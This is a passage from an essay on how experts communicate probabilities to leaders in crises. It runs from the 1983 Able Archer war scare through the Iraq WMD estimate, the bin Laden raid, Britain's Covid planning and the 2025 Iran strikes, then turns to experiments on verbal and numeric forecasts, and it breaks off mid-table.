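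Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, found that the version prepared for NATO allies contained even less information. It left out Able Archer and the Soviet reaction to it, although the allies had taken part in the exercise.

In June the CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a memorandum with a different emphasis. He listed a "rather stunning array of indicators" and argued that some of the Soviets' precautions placed a heavy burden on them. For example, they had kept army trucks back from the harvest and delayed troop rotations. Casey was right to consider this burden, because a government that only wants to look frightened can make speeches. Burdensome measures are better evidence of real fear, though these could also have been part of a long-planned military build-up. The next day, two senior officials suggested that Casey tell colleagues he had not meant to imply any immediate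 danger.

Reagan called the events in Casey's memorandum "really scary", according to his former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane. He had already written in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody should reassure them. It is unclear what prompted the entry. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no mention of Able Archer in the President's Daily Brief, and McFarlane told the board that he could not remember hearing about the exercise. But in a 2009 interview quoted by Jones, he recalled discussing the Soviet reaction with Reagan several times that November. His earlier account is probably more reliable, because documents about the war scare had become public between the two.

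### The 1990 review

Perroots's memorandum led the Board to examine hundreds of documents and conduct more than 75 interviews. The Board concluded that the agencies' 1984 estimates were "overconfident", especially about what Soviet leaders intended, because there had been little intelligence on this. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree with its view that the fear was real. It objected more strongly to the agencies' habit of defending a single conclusion by explaining away evidence that did not fit.

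The Board wanted analysts to set out in full each major explanation for the Soviet statements, such as propaganda, infighting in the Kremlin or real fear. Analysts would then give each explanation a rough probability, such as "two to one", and say how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. This is close to the idea of a decision threshold. A president who thought real fear was the least likely explanation might still have changed the exercises, because the consequences of wrongly rejecting it were so much worse.

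The Board did not follow its own advice. Its best-known finding is that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its dealings with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983. It also wrote that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack. Neither sentence gives even rough odds. "May have" fits a 5% chance as well as a 60% chance, and readers cannot tell from "hair trigger" how close anyone came to war.

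Odds would have helped because the finding combines several questions. Suppose there was a 30% chance that Soviet leaders seriously feared an attack, a 10% chance that this fear would have led them to prepare to strike first, and a 5% chance that an accident would then have set off the strike. On these invented figures, the chance of war would have been 0.15%. Even for someone certain that the fear was real, it would have been only 0.5%.

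Later writers made the Board's finding sound firmer. The Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer worried the Soviets, but immediately added that the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge". Jones and colleagues quote the first part, replace the second with an ellipsis and state that the war scare was real. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* (2015) states without qualification that Moscow "saw" the exercise as a deception operation for the countdown to nuclear war.

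### What the historians disagree about

Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, has made the main case that the scare was serious. He relies heavily on the Board's report, whose authors could read intercepts that are still secret, and on NATO and US Air Force records of what was new in the exercise. Miles objects that nearly all of these documents are Western. They show that some Americans believed the Soviets were afraid, which is weak evidence of what the Soviets thought. He adds that many books rely directly or indirectly on Gordievsky's recollections.

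The National Security Archive has since also published Soviet documents, including a secret speech by Yuri Andropov and Politburo-level warnings about NATO exercises. These documents strengthen the case that senior Soviet officials worried about war. But Andropov gave his speech as head of the KGB, before he became Soviet leader in November 1982, so it cannot show how he reacted to Able Archer a year later.

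Miles uses Stasi, Czechoslovak and Soviet party records and interviews with Soviet officers. East German military intelligence knew the script of the exercise in advance and told its leaders that it did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and mostly discussed domestic matters, though it had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down. The chief adviser on nuclear doctrine to the Soviet General Staff remembered a "period of great tension" but said there was never a "war scare".

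Fritz Ermarth, the CIA's main author of the May 1984 estimate, reached the same conclusion from American intelligence. He thought the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans". His evidence was independent of the archives Miles used later, which makes their agreement stronger evidence, though Ermarth was defending his own work.

The evidence on this side has gaps too. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, Andropov was too ill to attend meetings, and retired generals may not want to admit that they nearly panicked. One of Miles's best arguments also depends on a disputed date. Miles writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise script moved on to nuclear weapons. A government that feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then. But the Board found that flights were suspended until the 10th and that training returned to normal only on the 11th,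 when the exercise ended.

Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence at the time, takes a position between the two. He doubts that the Soviets were "crying wolf", but accepts that they may not have expected an imminent attack. His view fits the evidence best. Some Soviet air units took unusual precautions, and many officials thought the world had become more dangerous, but there is no good evidence that the men who could have ordered a nuclear strike came close to doing so.

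### Why the peaceful outcome settles so little

Nobody attacked in November 1983, but that is only weak evidence that the analysts who saw little danger were better calibrated. It is even weaker evidence than the peaceful outcome over Cuba was for choosing between the two estimates of the danger there. If one adviser had put the chance of war at 0.1% and another at 5%, someone who had thought them equally credible should now favour the first by only about 51 to 49.

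The May 1984 estimate is even harder to score because it was about what Soviet leaders believed. Peace was likely whether or not they were afraid, so only their private records could show whether the estimate was right. Even if those records proved it wrong, one mistake would not show that the agencies were generally overconfident.

The Board supported its criticism with a 1983 study by a CIA review panel, which had found the same faults, including an "addiction to single-outcome forecasting", in several failed estimates. This is useful evidence about how estimates go wrong, but the panel was studying failures. Analysts with the same habits may have been right on many other occasions, which the panel would also have had to include to measure calibration.

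### When there are only minutes

Perroots had time to wait for more information, but officers have only minutes when a warning system reports missiles already in flight. The Board estimated that Soviet leaders would usually have had no more than ten minutes to decide how to respond.

| Date | What the warning system showed | Cause | Why officers dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack on the United States | Data from a training scenario in the live American system | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
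| 3 June 1980 | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty computer chip in the American system | The numbers made no sense, and other sensors showed no missiles |
| 26 September 1983 | American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | A false detection by Soviet satellites | The duty officer judged it to be an error |
| 25 January 1995 | A rocket rising off the coast of Norway | A research rocket; Norway had told Russia, but the radar crews had not heard | Its path led away from Russia |

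In the two American cases, officers had a second source that did not share the fault. With the same illustrative figures as before, a satellite alarm raises the chance of an attack to about 0.2%. If an equally reliable and independent radar then detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.02%. But a Soviet leader who waited for the country's older radars to confirm a satellite alarm would have used up more than half of the available time, because the satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning of a missile launched from the United States and those radars about 13.

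Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983. The Conversation says he broke the rules by not informing his superiors, while Miles says he immediately called the alarm false and the General Staff accepted his view. Miles argues that generals who feared a surprise attack would have questioned Petrov's judgment, so their quick agreement shows that they did not expect one. But the satellite system was only about a year old, and they may not have trusted it. An alarm is less believable if an attack is unlikely to begin with or if false alarms are common, and the generals' reaction does not show which of these reasons they had in mind.

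In the first three cases, officers dismissed the alarm before a national leader had to decide anything. In 1995 the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Specialists disagree about how seriously he or his generals took the danger. Relations with the United States were good that winter, which gave them a strong reason to expect an innocent explanation. The same radar signal would have been harder to dismiss in the autumn of 1983.

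## Briefings in later crises

Historians waited decades for the main records on Cuba and Able Archer. In four later cases, official inquiries, interviews and a leak revealed much sooner what experts had told their leaders, although accounts of the private meetings are still based largely on memory.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on a war against Iraq, several senators pressed for a National Intelligence Estimate on Saddam Hussein's weapons. Senator Carl Levin wanted it to cover the likelihood that Saddam would use the weapons against the United States. Such estimates typically took three to six months, but the agencies finished this one in under three weeks. They built the draft from existing papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts.

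The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002), the summary at the front of the estimate, said that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons" and that, if nobody stopped Iraq, it "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade". The summary ended with a list of how confident the agencies were in some of their judgments.

| Confidence | Judgment |
|---|---|
| High | Iraq has chemical and biological weapons |
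| High | Iraq is continuing its weapons programmes and expanding some of them |
| High | The agencies are not detecting parts of these programmes |
| High | Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year of obtaining enough fissile material |
| Moderate | Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 |
| Low | When Saddam would use his weapons |
| Low | Whether he would secretly attack the United States |
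| Low | Whether he would, in desperation, share weapons with al-Qaeda |

Levin's question was among the low-confidence items, and it was probably the most important one for a decision about war. The agencies were sure that Saddam had the weapons but had little idea whether he would use them, and a hurried reader could easily remember only the first point.

For the chemical and biological weapons, analysts also gave "high confidence" in place of a likelihood. Analysts can have good evidence that something is 75% likely, but "has" presents it as certain. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which reviewed the estimate in 2004, accepted that analysts had reason to think Iraq might have kept weapons from before the 1991 Gulf War. It objected that they had presented their judgments as facts, when most of what they knew was more than ten years old.

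The committee also found that analysts had based judgments on earlier judgments without carrying the uncertainty forward. They thought a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical weapons activity. Largely from that, they judged that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons, and largely from that judgment, they concluded that it had started producing them again. If each of these three steps had a 75% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones were, the conclusion had only about a 42% chance unless other evidence supported it. A conclusion reached this way could be more likely wrong than right even if each analyst was justified in writing "probably".

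The agencies' high confidence that they were missing something is odder. They explained the lack of clear evidence by Iraq's efforts to hide its programmes. Iraq did hide things, but hiding can only make a failed search weaker evidence against the weapons; it can't make it evidence for them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq has active programmes, and that a search would fail half the time if it did and 95% of the time if it didn't. A failed search should then lower the estimate to about 68%.

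Some readers would also have missed how serious the dissent was. "Most agencies" believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy's technical experts thought the tubes were poorly suited to this, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were probably for artillery rockets. The WMD Commission, a presidential panel that investigated the failure, warned that phrases like "most agencies believe" can hide that the dissenters know more about the subject than the majority. In the majority's favour, the Department of Energy agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme and disputed only the purpose of the tubes.

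President George W. Bush and his senior officials had been reading about Iraq's weapons in the President's Daily Brief long before the estimate appeared. The commission saw only a limited selection of these articles, but thought them worse than the estimate. Some had titles more alarming than their text, and some credited several sources with information that came mostly from one. The commission also noticed that when an official asked a follow-up question, the agencies often answered with another article for the whole group. One official's intense interest in Iraq could therefore produce many articles that made the threat look larger to everyone else.

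The best-known briefing took place in the Oval Office on 21 December 2002, when the CIA's director, George Tenet, and his deputy went through the case against Iraq. According to Bob Woodward's book *Plan of Attack*, as quoted in Time, Bush said "Nice try" and asked whether "this is the best we've got", and Tenet told him, "It's a slam-dunk case." In NPR's *Tenet Retraces the Path to War in Iraq* (2007), Tenet said the meeting was about what the government could tell the public, and that he had meant the CIA could easily improve a weak presentation. He called the remark a passing comment and said a colleague had to remind him he had made it. Woodward replied, in a passage that National Review reprinted, that a public case could hardly be a slam dunk unless Tenet believed the intelligence behind it.

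Both versions are recollections of a conversation, and both may have the words right. They differ on whether Tenet was certain about Iraq's weapons or about the CIA's ability to make the case that Iraq had them. Bush had just said that the evidence looked thin, so he could easily have taken an answer about the presentation as an answer about the weapons. The remark probably matters less than its fame suggests, because Congress had authorised the war in October, and Tenet wrote that he knew of no serious debate within the administration about whether the threat was imminent.

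The CIA released a more confident, unclassified version of the estimate on 4 October, a week before the vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared this version with the parts of the secret estimate that the government later released. It found "striking differences" and accused the agencies of misrepresenting their own intelligence. The Senate committee reached a similar conclusion, according to *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004).

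The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and searchers found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. The Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the intelligence error. The WMD Commission told Bush in its *WMD transmittal letter* that the agencies had reported what they believed and "were simply wrong". Jessica Mathews, president of the Carnegie Endowment, thought the Senate committee was "denying the obvious", because senior officials had demanded raw intelligence and set up their own intelligence cell in the Pentagon.

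The daily briefs show that officials can put pressure on analysts without ordering them to change a judgment, and the inquiries may be right that nobody gave such an order. If officials keep asking about the same threat, analysts will keep writing about it, and each report will seem to confirm the last.

Officials also went further than the analysts. Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the Senate committee concluded in 2008 that the intelligence did not support several of the administration's claims. Republican members disputed this. Tenet admitted that he had failed to tell Vice President Dick Cheney that parts of an August 2002 speech did not match the intelligence.

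### Abbottabad, 2011

Obama said that the CIA first told him about the compound in Abbottabad in August 2010. Nicholas Rasmussen, then a White House counterterrorism official, recalled in an interview with West Point's Combating Terrorism Center that by early 2011 officials were trying to work out whether an important terrorist was living there and, if so, whether it was Osama bin Laden. For example, an adviser who was 90% sure that an important terrorist lived there, and thought there was a 75% chance that such a man would be bin Laden, should have put the chance of finding bin Laden at about 68%. An adviser who treated the two questions as one would have given a higher figure.

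Obama heard estimates ranging from 30% to 95%, but the journalist Mark Bowden, whose account Friedman and Zeckhauser rely on, reports that most people at the key meeting estimated about 80%. Sources disagree about who gave the lowest estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute it to a "Red Team" of analysts instructed to challenge the evidence. Emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011) quotes Woodward's report that Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, said about 40%. These accounts rest on what participants told reporters after the raid succeeded.

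The 60% given by Morell, the CIA's deputy director, is hard to interpret because it seems to reflect his distrust of intelligence in general as well as the evidence about Abbottabad. Hot Air's *Obama planned to try Bin Laden in federal court* (2012) quotes him telling Bowden that even if a human source had said directly that bin Laden was there, "I still wouldn't be above 60 percent." Taken literally, this cannot be right, because even if the source was only twice as likely to say so when it was true as when it was false, the report should have raised 60% to 75%. Morell also said that the case for Iraq's weapons had been "much stronger", and he seems to have set a ceiling on what he would believe after Iraq.

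Morell said at an event reported by the Hayden Center that Iraq had taught the agency to give a confidence level along with a judgment. In the Abbottabad discussions, officials seem to have treated the two as one again. The Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, called the figures percentages of confidence. In an oral history quoted in the Miller Center's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, another official remembers telling Obama, "I am very confident that that's him."

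Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and probabilities that "disguised uncertainty". He settled on even odds, but days after the raid he told CBS (2011) that it had been "a 55/45 situation". In his 2020 memoir he returned to 50-50. He was probably using both figures to describe how unsure he felt, which gives some support to Kay and King's view that he was not calculating.

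Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's advisers should have combined the estimates for him. Everyone would have seen the same evidence and given a number, and somebody would have weighted the answers by credibility. Obama would then have heard one probability and how much new information might change it. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given the Red Team's figure less weight because its members had orders to be sceptical, and would have watched for overconfidence in the CIA team leader who said 95%, since he had worked on the hunt for bin Laden.

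The exact weights matter less than one might expect. The four figures (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) average 69%. Without the lowest, the average is 78%, and without the lowest and highest, it is 70%. All three averages are well above even odds. But a single figure would have hidden Morell's doubts.

The uncertainty about whether bin Laden was in the house influenced which plan Obama chose. He told CBS that sending in helicopters was riskier in some ways than the alternatives, but that he wanted to be able to say they had "definitely got the guy". Troops could identify who was in the house, but a bombing might have left that unknown. Obama's greatest worry was whether the troops could get in and out safely, and he said that their skill persuaded him to go ahead. By that account, how likely he thought the raid was to succeed mattered at least as much as how likely he thought bin Laden was to be there.

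The troops killed bin Laden in the compound, but a single outcome is again only modest evidence for the higher estimates. The National Interest's *Presidential Judgment and Unpredictable Outcomes* makes the same point about Obama's advisers. The press later praised or blamed them according to whether they had supported a raid that happened to work. If the man in the house had been a wealthy prince from Dubai, to use Obama's example, critics would have cited the 95% estimate as proof that the CIA had learned nothing from Iraq.

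### Covid-19 in Britain, 2020

In February 2020 British ministers needed to know how far the new coronavirus might spread and whether hospitals would cope. Part of the answer was a "reasonable worst case", a scenario that British officials use for planning. It is meant to be bad enough to test the country's preparations but still plausible. It is not a forecast and need not come with odds.

Baroness Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, says in her statement on its *Module 2 Report* that all four UK governments knew of the scenario for Covid-19, in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus and a great many people would die. She also found that they seriously failed to appreciate the level of risk, and called February "a lost month".

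The scenario's name may help explain how both things could be true, because a "worst case" sounds like something that probably won't happen. In the simplest mathematical model of an epidemic, a virus eventually infects about 80% of the population if each infected person starts by infecting two others and nobody changes their behaviour. Early estimates of that number for Covid-19 were mostly between two and three, so the "worst case" for infections was close to what the model predicted if the government did nothing. A minister who took it for a remote possibility would have been badly misled, even though the 80% was a reasonable figure.

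Evidence to the inquiry suggests that a forecast also became a planning scenario before it reached ministers. The journalist Laura Oliver reported on the questioning of Graham Medley, an epidemiologist who led the government's group of pandemic modellers. Medley said that by late February the modellers were clear that the National Health Service (NHS) would be overwhelmed, although they needed clinicians' help to work out how badly. The inquiry's barrister asked why they hadn't said so, pointing out that the minutes of a meeting of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, recorded only a need for "reasonable worst-case planning for the NHS". Medley replied that that was a question for the people who wrote the minutes.

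Medley was recalling events from years earlier, and had an interest in showing that his group had seen the danger. If he remembered correctly, though, the change in wording was serious, because "the NHS will be overwhelmed" calls for immediate action, while a health service should always plan for a reasonable worst case. SAGE gave ministers an agreed view, and it is easier for a committee to agree that planning is needed than that disaster is coming. Ministers who read only the agreed view could not tell how alarmed the modellers were.

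Poor wording explains at most part of the delay. Even a 10% chance of the worst case would have justified expanding testing in February, since that would have cost far less than such an epidemic. The inquiry found that the test and trace system was inadequate and that governments still failed to take the necessary steps. Ministers may have understood the danger fairly well but been slow to act.

Britain went into its first national lockdown on 23 March. Hallett concluded that the lockdowns saved lives, but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do. It is almost impossible to judge how accurate the scenario was. Far fewer than 80% of people caught the virus in the first wave, but the 80% figure applied only if nobody acted to slow the spread, and people did act.

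### Iran's nuclear sites, 2025

On 22 June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Officials then needed to know how much damage the bombs had done and how long Iran would take to recover. Within hours, President Donald Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear programme. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, points out that he said this before the intelligence agencies had released any formal assessment.

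The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote a preliminary report within about a day and a half. According to NPR's *Pentagon chief* (2025), the agency described the damage as "limited" and thought the strikes might have set Iran back by only a few months. It expressed low confidence in this judgment. It had not consulted the other agencies, and full assessments of bomb damage usually take weeks. Officials described the report to journalists on 24 June.

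The administration used the agency's own caution against it. The White House's *CNN Spews Fake News Based on Leaked Low-Confidence Intel* (2025) listed low confidence, gaps in the evidence and lack of consultation as reasons to dismiss the report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that the report was "preliminary" and "low confidence", and that any assessment that the damage was less than devastating was "speculating with other motives" (The Washington Times, 2025).

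Hegseth was right that nobody should have treated the report as final. But low confidence in the DIA's estimate did not mean that the opposite was true, because the damage could have turned out to be greater or smaller than estimated. The thin evidence did not help Trump's case either, since he had announced the result with even less. The DIA had said it would refine the report as more intelligence came in, so the sensible response was to wait for the next one.

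The White House also published a list of statements to contradict the DIA. Several of them were about something else.

| Source | What it assessed | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, preliminary report | Time for the programme to recover | A few months |
| General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Physical state of the three sites | "Extremely severe damage and destruction" |
| David Albright, a nuclear weapons specialist | Iran's centrifuge enrichment programme | "Effectively destroyed" |
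| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Time for Iran to be able to develop nuclear weapons | "Many years", and indefinitely if Iran cannot get nuclear material |

Caine could have been right about the buildings even if the DIA was right about the delay, because a country with enough enriched uranium and some equipment elsewhere may not need those buildings. The Israeli commission's estimate did conflict with the DIA's, but part of it depended on Iran having no access to nuclear material. According to Just Security, the DIA believed Iran had moved its enriched uranium before the strikes. Much of the dispute therefore depended on where the uranium was, which neither "obliterated" nor "limited" described.

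After the report leaked, officials argued more about loyalty than about evidence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the leakers "professional stabbers", according to Fortune. The heads of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued statements that described more severe damage and cited "new intelligence". They may well have had it, since estimates often change in the days after an attack. But the president had already publicly committed himself to one answer, and outsiders, who could not examine the intelligence, had no good way to tell whether the agency heads were revising their estimates or just supporting him.

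On 22 August Hegseth fired the head of the DIA, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Marshall Independent's *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of damage from Iran strikes* (2025) attributes the news to anonymous officials. Many people linked the firing to the agency's assessment of damage from the Iran strikes. The timing makes this plausible, but Hegseth fired two other senior officers at the same time, and they had nothing to do with the assessment.

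Whatever his reason was, analysts could conclude that an unwelcome estimate can end a career. If they do, they may report heavy damage regardless of what they find, and a president could not then learn from their reports how much damage was done. They may also stop writing "low confidence" because they have seen officials use it to discredit a report, or delay early estimates until they feel safe publishing them, when it is too late for the estimates to be useful.

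### What famous cases can show

In all four cases, listeners could misunderstand what a statement was about. Tenet's "slam dunk" could refer to the weapons or to the presentation, and a percentage about Abbottabad could refer to the chance that bin Laden was there or to the quality of the evidence. Ministers could mistake a forecast for a planning exercise, and the public could mistake damage to buildings for delay to a programme. More precise probabilities would have helped only after somebody had established what they referred to.

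Leaders' public statements also seem to have made estimates harder to correct. Cheney had publicly described the threat from Iraq before the agencies wrote their estimate, and Trump had declared victory before the DIA wrote its report. The hunt for bin Laden was secret, so Obama and his advisers had no public position to defend and could disagree freely. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three cases that differ in many other ways.

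A larger difficulty is that people remember these briefings because of how things turned out or because somebody leaked them. Suppose governments hold 1,000 crisis briefings, 900 with vague wording and 100 with clear wording, and 5% of each kind end in disaster. That makes 45 disasters after vague briefings and 5 after clear ones. A researcher who studied only the disasters would find vague wording in 90% of them and might well blame it, although clear briefings ended in disaster at the same rate. To learn whether wording matters, the researcher would also need the 950 briefings that didn't end in disaster, and most briefings of that kind are secret or forgotten.

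Earlier cases also influenced later ones. Tenet told NPR that before 1991 analysts had believed Iraq was eight or nine years from a nuclear weapon, and that inspectors then found it had been six months away. He said this history shaped the analysts' thinking in 2002, when they worried about what they might be missing and overestimated Iraq's weapons. In 2011, Morell had the Iraq error in mind when he refused to put the probability that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound above 60%.

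## Experiments with words and numbers

In an experiment, researchers can give one group a forecast in words and a similar group the same forecast in numbers, then compare their answers. In a real crisis the leader hears only one version, so no one can tell from the record whether a clearer briefing would have changed the decision. Most participants in the experiments have been members of the public answering questions online, though a few experiments used military officers and civil servants.

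### What readers take the words to mean

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of the IPCC's probability scale that Budescu and his colleagues ran in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the IPCC authors meant. In one, the IPCC had written that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. One group could look at the official scale, while the other saw the numerical range inside every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

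In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu teaches, the vast majority thought "very likely" meant around 70%. Putting numbers in the sentence doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme words. But Wintle, Fraser and colleagues report in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) that the share across all the words rose only from 27% to 40%.

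Most answers were therefore wrong even when the correct range was in front of the reader, partly because the IPCC's ranges overlap. Readers' interpretations also varied with their politics and their existing beliefs about climate change, so some may have reported their own view instead of the IPCC's. A leader who distrusts an intelligence agency could easily do the same.

Budescu wants the IPCC to redefine its words to match what people naturally take them to mean. When he applied such definitions to the Australian and British answers, about 40% fell in the right range, compared with 26% under the official ones. But "very likely" and "very unlikely" would then cover wider ranges, making them less useful to a leader with a decision threshold of 5% or 10%. His other proposal avoids this problem by having authors always print a range, which they could narrow when the evidence allowed, as in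 "Likely (65%-75%)".

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American scale, whose ranges don't overlap. Their 924 participants, more than half of them Australian, read eight statements from US intelligence reports, including one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the analysts meant.

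The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone thought "very unlikely" meant 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 points they covered together, an overlap of 53%.

| How participants could see the official ranges | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
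| By clicking on a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By moving the mouse over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with a link clicked it, and those who did looked up about two of the eight statements. On this evidence, few readers would have turned to Kent's table even if the CIA had printed it inside the back cover of every estimate. Someone listening to a spoken briefing has no table to look at, so the briefer has to say the number.

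Readers also disagreed more about what "unlikely" and "very unlikely" meant than about what "likely" and "very likely" meant. This matters for crisis briefings because many warnings are about disasters that analysts think will probably not happen.

Neither experiment tested numbers without words, but psychologists did so in a study of 1,202 Canadian and American adults. Participants read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. The results below come from the 902 who had first seen NATO's scale with its numerical ranges, where "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. Some of them read a version of the forecast that used "likely", or that used "die" instead of "survive".

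| Wording | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Best estimates of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| "It is unlikely that half of these civilians will survive" | 40% | 37% |
| The same, with "(namely, there is a 10% - 40% chance)" after "unlikely" | 69% | 9% |
| "There is a 10% - 40% chance that half of these civilians will survive" | 69% | 6% |

Numbers alone worked as well as numbers and words together. Among people who saw only words, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. About one in nine of them gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate, which suggests that they could not turn the word into a number.

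The forecast contained the word "half", which may have made some readers think of 50%. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people from the same online panel gave "unlikely" an average of 48% in a 2019 experiment about a stock price. Wintle's participants, who had volunteered for a larger research project, gave it 22% when they saw the word on its own. Volunteers may have been more attentive than people on a paid panel. A minister in a crisis would presumably be attentive too, so ministers may be less confused than the paid panel was.

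Printing the official range can also mislead readers. If an analyst thinks the chance of an attack is about 15% and writes "unlikely (10%-40%)", the range only defines the word "unlikely", but a reader may think the agency worked out those limits for this particular attack. Writing "about 15%" is shorter and avoids this problem.

### Combining probabilities and passing them on

Leaders often have to combine several judgments. Suppose analysts report that hostages are "likely" to be in a building, and that soldiers are "very likely" to rescue them if they are there. On the American scale these phrases mean 55–80% and 80–95%, so the chance of a successful rescue is between 44% and 76%. A leader who has heard two encouraging phrases will probably not suspect that the chance could be as low as 44%, which counts as "unlikely" on the same scale.

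Psychologists have asked people to average and multiply probabilities, giving some of them words and others numbers. People who were good with numbers did better when the probabilities were given as numbers, but their skill made no difference when they were given as words. A finance minister who is excellent at arithmetic therefore gains little from that skill when a briefing contains only words. People also gave the same word different values within a short time, although the Dutch analysts described earlier were fairly consistent.

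Estimates also have to stay accurate when people pass them on. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) tested this with official messages about politics, the environment, public health and the economy, and found that numbers were more likely than words to be passed on accurately and without bias. But people can repeat a number correctly and still change its meaning. All three records of the air-strike discussions of 21 October 1962 contain the figure of 90%, but they differ on what it was 90% of.

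### Words that sound like advice

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment after reading that there was "some possibility" it would work as after reading that its success was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given both phrases the same probability.

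This is called directionality, and it may help explain what happened at Fukushima. "Not zero" draws attention to the chance that a nuclear chain reaction will happen, just as "some possibility" draws attention to the chance of a cure. Madarame could have expressed the same probability by calling a chain reaction "very unlikely", and the ministers might have been less worried.

In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) studied how directionality affects trust in a forecaster. Earlier experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark had suggested that forecasters keep more credibility if they use numbers. But in those experiments the less probable outcome always happened, so the forecaster always looked wrong. Collins and Mandel also tested forecasts that looked right.

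The participants, 258 in the first experiment and 601 in the second, imagined consulting a financial adviser about a company's shares. The adviser told them that a substantial rise was "unlikely" or had "about a 20% chance" (25% in the second experiment), or that it was "likely" or had "about a 70% chance" (75% in the second). They then imagined following the forecast, buying if it was high and not buying if it was low, and learned how the shares had performed. They rated how accurate the adviser was, how much blame or credit the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

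| Forecast of a rise | What the shares did | More credible format | Difference in standard deviations (first and second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rose | Number | 0.96 and 0.80 |
| Low | Fell | Word | 0.80 and 0.46 |
| High | Rose or fell | No clear difference | None |

Participants took "unlikely" as advice not to buy the shares. They felt badly advised when the shares rose and grateful when the shares fell. "About a 20% chance" was more ambiguous, because it draws attention to the possibility of a rise while implying that one is improbable. In the second experiment, participants thought a low number conveyed the probability more clearly than it conveyed a recommendation, and that "unlikely" did the reverse. On average they thought "unlikely" meant 48%, so they got clear advice from the word but little idea of the probability.

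Participants also judged the adviser unfairly, since a single rise cannot show that "20%" was wrong. They cared mainly about whether the implied advice had turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for that, the adviser's credibility was almost unrelated to how close the stated probability had been to the outcome.

This gives analysts a reason to prefer words when they describe a danger they think improbable. If the chance of an attack is 20%, an analyst who wrote "unlikely" looks better than one who wrote "20%" in the four cases out of five when nothing happens, and worse in the one when the attack comes. With the differences from the first experiment, the analyst who wrote "unlikely" looks better on average, because 0.80 × 0.80 is more than 0.20 × 0.96. This calculation leaves out how serious the mistake is. Analysts get little credit for correctly predicting that an attack won't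 come, whereas failing to predict one can ruin a career, so a cautious analyst might still choose the number.

Collins and Mandel suggest giving forecasts in numbers and advice as a reasoned argument. This would suit intelligence agencies, which have traditionally tried to avoid recommending policy. "An attack is unlikely" can sound like advice to do nothing, which the analyst may not intend, whereas "there is about a 20% chance of an attack" leaves more of the decision to the leader.

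### Choosing words in order to persuade

Advisers sometimes want a particular decision, and this affects how they state the odds. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) paired 500 senders, who knew the exact chance of drawing a red ball from a box, with 500 receivers, who had to guess it. The senders could send a number or a phrase such as "it is probable". They sometimes earned more if the receiver guessed accurately, and sometimes if the receiver guessed high or low.

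Senders rewarded for accuracy chose words over numbers only 14% of the time. A reward for persuading the receiver raised this share by 25 percentage points. Most people didn't like to send a false number, even when it would have paid. Only about a quarter of the numbers erred by more than three points in the direction that paid the sender, compared with about half of the phrases. A sender who knows the chance is 57% would have to lie to write "66%", but could write "probable" and still feel fairly honest.

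| Average error in the receiver's guess | After a number | After words |
|---|---|---|
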